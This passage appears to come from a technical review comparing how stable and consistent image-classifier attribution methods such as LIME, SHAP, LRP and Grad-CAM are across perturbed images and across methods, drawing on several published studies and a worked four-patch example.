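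Filtering out pairs with different predicted classes removed most of the data, up to 99% of pairs in some conditions. Without the filter, the study would mostly have compared explanations of different predictions. On average, 0.1% of pairs kept their class after a shift, 0.8% after brightening and 1.0% after compression. The networks for CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO had not been trained on those datasets, which probably made their predictions fragile.

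That can't explain the ImageNet results, because the networks had been trained on ImageNet. According to the supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, fewer than 0.1% of ImageNet predictions survived compression, although about 70% survived noise. The image processing may have been faulty. The numbers of remaining pairs are also inconsistent. The smallest group supposedly had 553 pairs, but 0.1% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images is only ten.

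The ImageNet results for rotation and noise are more reliable because at least a third of the predictions stayed the same. Averaged over the four networks, LIME scored 0.39 for rotation and 0.50 for noise, while Grad-CAM scored 0.76 and 0.88, so Grad-CAM's lead doesn't depend on the doubtful conditions. The order of the lower-ranked methods is less certain. In the supplement's MS-COCO results, LIME averages 0.47 and GradientSHAP 0.46, the reverse of their order in the main results.

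### Medical images

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested the stability of ten attribution methods on skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, using eight networks. The methods included AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, but not LIME or SHAP. When the contrast of the skin photographs was reduced, the transformers were still 90% to 92% accurate, and the structural similarity between the original and new AttnLRP maps was 0.86 to 0.89. After JPEG compression, the similarity was lower, at 0.59 to 0.76.

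Compression also lowered the transformers' accuracy to between 72% and 80%, so some of the new maps explained different predictions. The contrast test is better evidence about the explanations themselves.

When Repetto and colleagues compared AttnLRP with LibraGrad, another method for transformers, the ranking again depended on the measure. After compression, AttnLRP did better on structural similarity and on the distance between pixel values. LibraGrad did better on a measure that averages each map over small neighbourhoods and then compares where the relevance lies. A doctor who wants to know roughly which part of a lesion matters might care more about this last measure.

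They also searched for changes of at most 2/255 per pixel that would alter a map without changing the predicted class. AttnLRP maps of retinal scans barely changed, with structural similarities of at least 0.96. For chest X-rays, the similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.92, so the stability of even this relatively stable method depended on the images and the network.

### When the network itself is unstable

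An unstable explanation may accurately describe an unstable network. In the example above, slightly darkening patch 1 changed the epsilon-LRP map because the slope of the score dropped from 1 to 0. A map that stayed the same would have been wrong about the local behaviour. Filtering by predicted class doesn't remove this problem, since the class can stay the same while the network's confidence or the evidence behind it changes.

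Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, propose to compare explanations only for inputs that the network itself scores similarly. A new image x' counts as similar to x if

|F(x) - F(x')| ≤ δ and ‖x - x'‖ ≤ ρ

where F is the logit of the predicted class and δ and ρ are chosen limits. The measure is the average distance between the map of x and the maps of such images, so lower is better. To find these images, they train a small generative network separately for each original image, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray. In one of their examples, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel would have caused about half of the copies to be misclassified.

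Kiourti and colleagues tested eight methods, including LRP but not LIME or SHAP, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. For each dataset they trained an accurate network and a poor one. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, but an older sensitivity measure did not. On CIFAR-10, the older measure placed Integrated Gradients last for the accurate network and fourth for the poor one. They conclude that their measure separates weaknesses of the explanation method from weaknesses of the network.

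The constant order is weaker evidence than it seems. The measure, as defined, doesn't put the maps on a common scale, so a method that always produces small numbers will have small distances in any network. The limit on the logit, δ = 5, was also loose. A fall of 5 in the predicted class's logit reduces that class's odds by a factor of about 148 if the other logits stay the same.

A similar score does not guarantee similar behaviour either. The two four-patch images above have scores of 0.51 and 0.50 and differ by only 0.01 in one patch, so they would count as similar under almost any limits, and epsilon-LRP would get a poor result for describing a real change in the slope. Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated Gradients showed the opposite pattern,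 which led them to ask whether there is a trade-off between stability and fidelity.

*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Hanxiao Tan, 2025) instead allows an explanation to change, provided that it changes when the prediction does. Hanxiao Tan is not the Tan who co-wrote GLIME.

1. It divides the image into about 15 to 20 superpixels and makes 5,000 copies with random superpixels removed.
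2. For each copy, it records how far the prediction moves and how well the new map's ranking of pixels correlates with the old one.
3. It combines the results to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to each superpixel, and how sensitive the map is.
4. It computes the rank correlation between these two sets of sensitivities.

A score of 1 means that the superpixels rank in the same order by their effect on the prediction as by their effect on the map, and a random map averages about 0. LRP scored 0.609 on MNIST with a small convolutional network, but -0.012 on CIFAR-10 with the deeper ResNet18. DeepLIFT scored highest on CIFAR-10, at 0.351. On photographs of traffic signs, LRP scored about the same as on CIFAR-10.

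This is the most direct evidence here that a result for LRP on digits can fail to hold on colour images, but the dataset and the network both changed, so either could be the cause. If the test used the epsilon rule throughout, the fall would fit the earlier finding that this rule inherits noisy gradients in deep networks. A composite rule might do better. Tan did not test SHAP, and left out LIME because running it on thousands of altered copies would take too long.

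Using rankings also affects the result. A simpler version of the test removes one patch at a time from the full four-patch image. The score changes by 1 for patches 1 to 3 and by 0.5 for patch 4. Removing patch 1 reverses the order of the epsilon-LRP values, while removing patch 4 leaves it unchanged, so the map is most sensitive to the patches that matter most and the correlation is 1. For SHAP, removing patch 1 leaves the order unchanged and removing patch 4 reverses it, so the correlation is -1.

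Yet the SHAP values change by a total of 1 when patch 1 disappears and 0.5 when patch 4 does, exactly matching the changes in score. SHAP fails only because this version of the test compares rankings instead of values.

### Methods that disagree about the same image

Different methods can also disagree about the same image, which is separate from whether one method is stable across two images. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) were the first to study this disagreement systematically. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most of them counted it as disagreement if the top features, their order or their signs differed. Almost none compared the attribution values, because methods calculate these on different scales.

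Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-18. LIME and KernelSHAP, using the same superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.898, and 95% of their top features matched. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Measured agreement therefore depends heavily on whether the features are regions or pixels.

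The high agreement between LIME and KernelSHAP is less reassuring than it looks, because both fit a linear model to the classifier's scores on masked images and can therefore share the same errors. The superpixels also came from maps that outline objects. These maps usually divide a photograph into only a few regions, and two methods can agree more easily when there are few regions to compare. Krishna and colleagues also used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, which removes much of the random variation that users of LIME encounter.

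Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong. Epsilon-LRP and SHAP rank the four patches in opposite orders, yet each correctly predicts the effect of a different removal. Methods can also disagree because they use different baselines, because one sampled too few masks, or because both are wrong in different ways.

In practice, people often choose between conflicting explanations on other grounds. Krishna and colleagues showed another group of 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations of a model that predicts reoffending. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third whether the explanation matched their intuition. Neither criterion would help detect that a network relies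 on something unexpected, such as a hospital stamp.

Combining the methods is another option. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues treated the rankings of ten methods as votes. The ten included GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP but not LIME or LRP. They divided each image into 14-by-14-pixel patches, combined the rankings, and masked the 20 highest-ranked patches. On ImageNet with a ResNet-18, the best single method scored 0.34 on this test, where lower is better. Simple averaging scored 0.37, and four voting schemes applied to all ten methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39.

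The voting schemes assume that each ranking equals a true ranking plus random errors, with large errors less likely than small ones. When Xu and colleagues kept only top explanations that roughly fitted this assumption, the scores improved to between 0.30 and 0.32. They attribute the improvement to the better fit, but leaving out poor explanations could account for some of it.

Assuming one true ranking is harder to justify when methods measure different things. Averaging the epsilon-LRP and SHAP values of the four-patch image gives about 0.67 for each of patches 1 to 3 and 0.5 for patch 4. These averages predict a score of 0.83 after removing patch 1 and -0.5 after removing patches 1 to 3. The true score is 0.5 in both cases, and each original map predicted it correctly in one of them.
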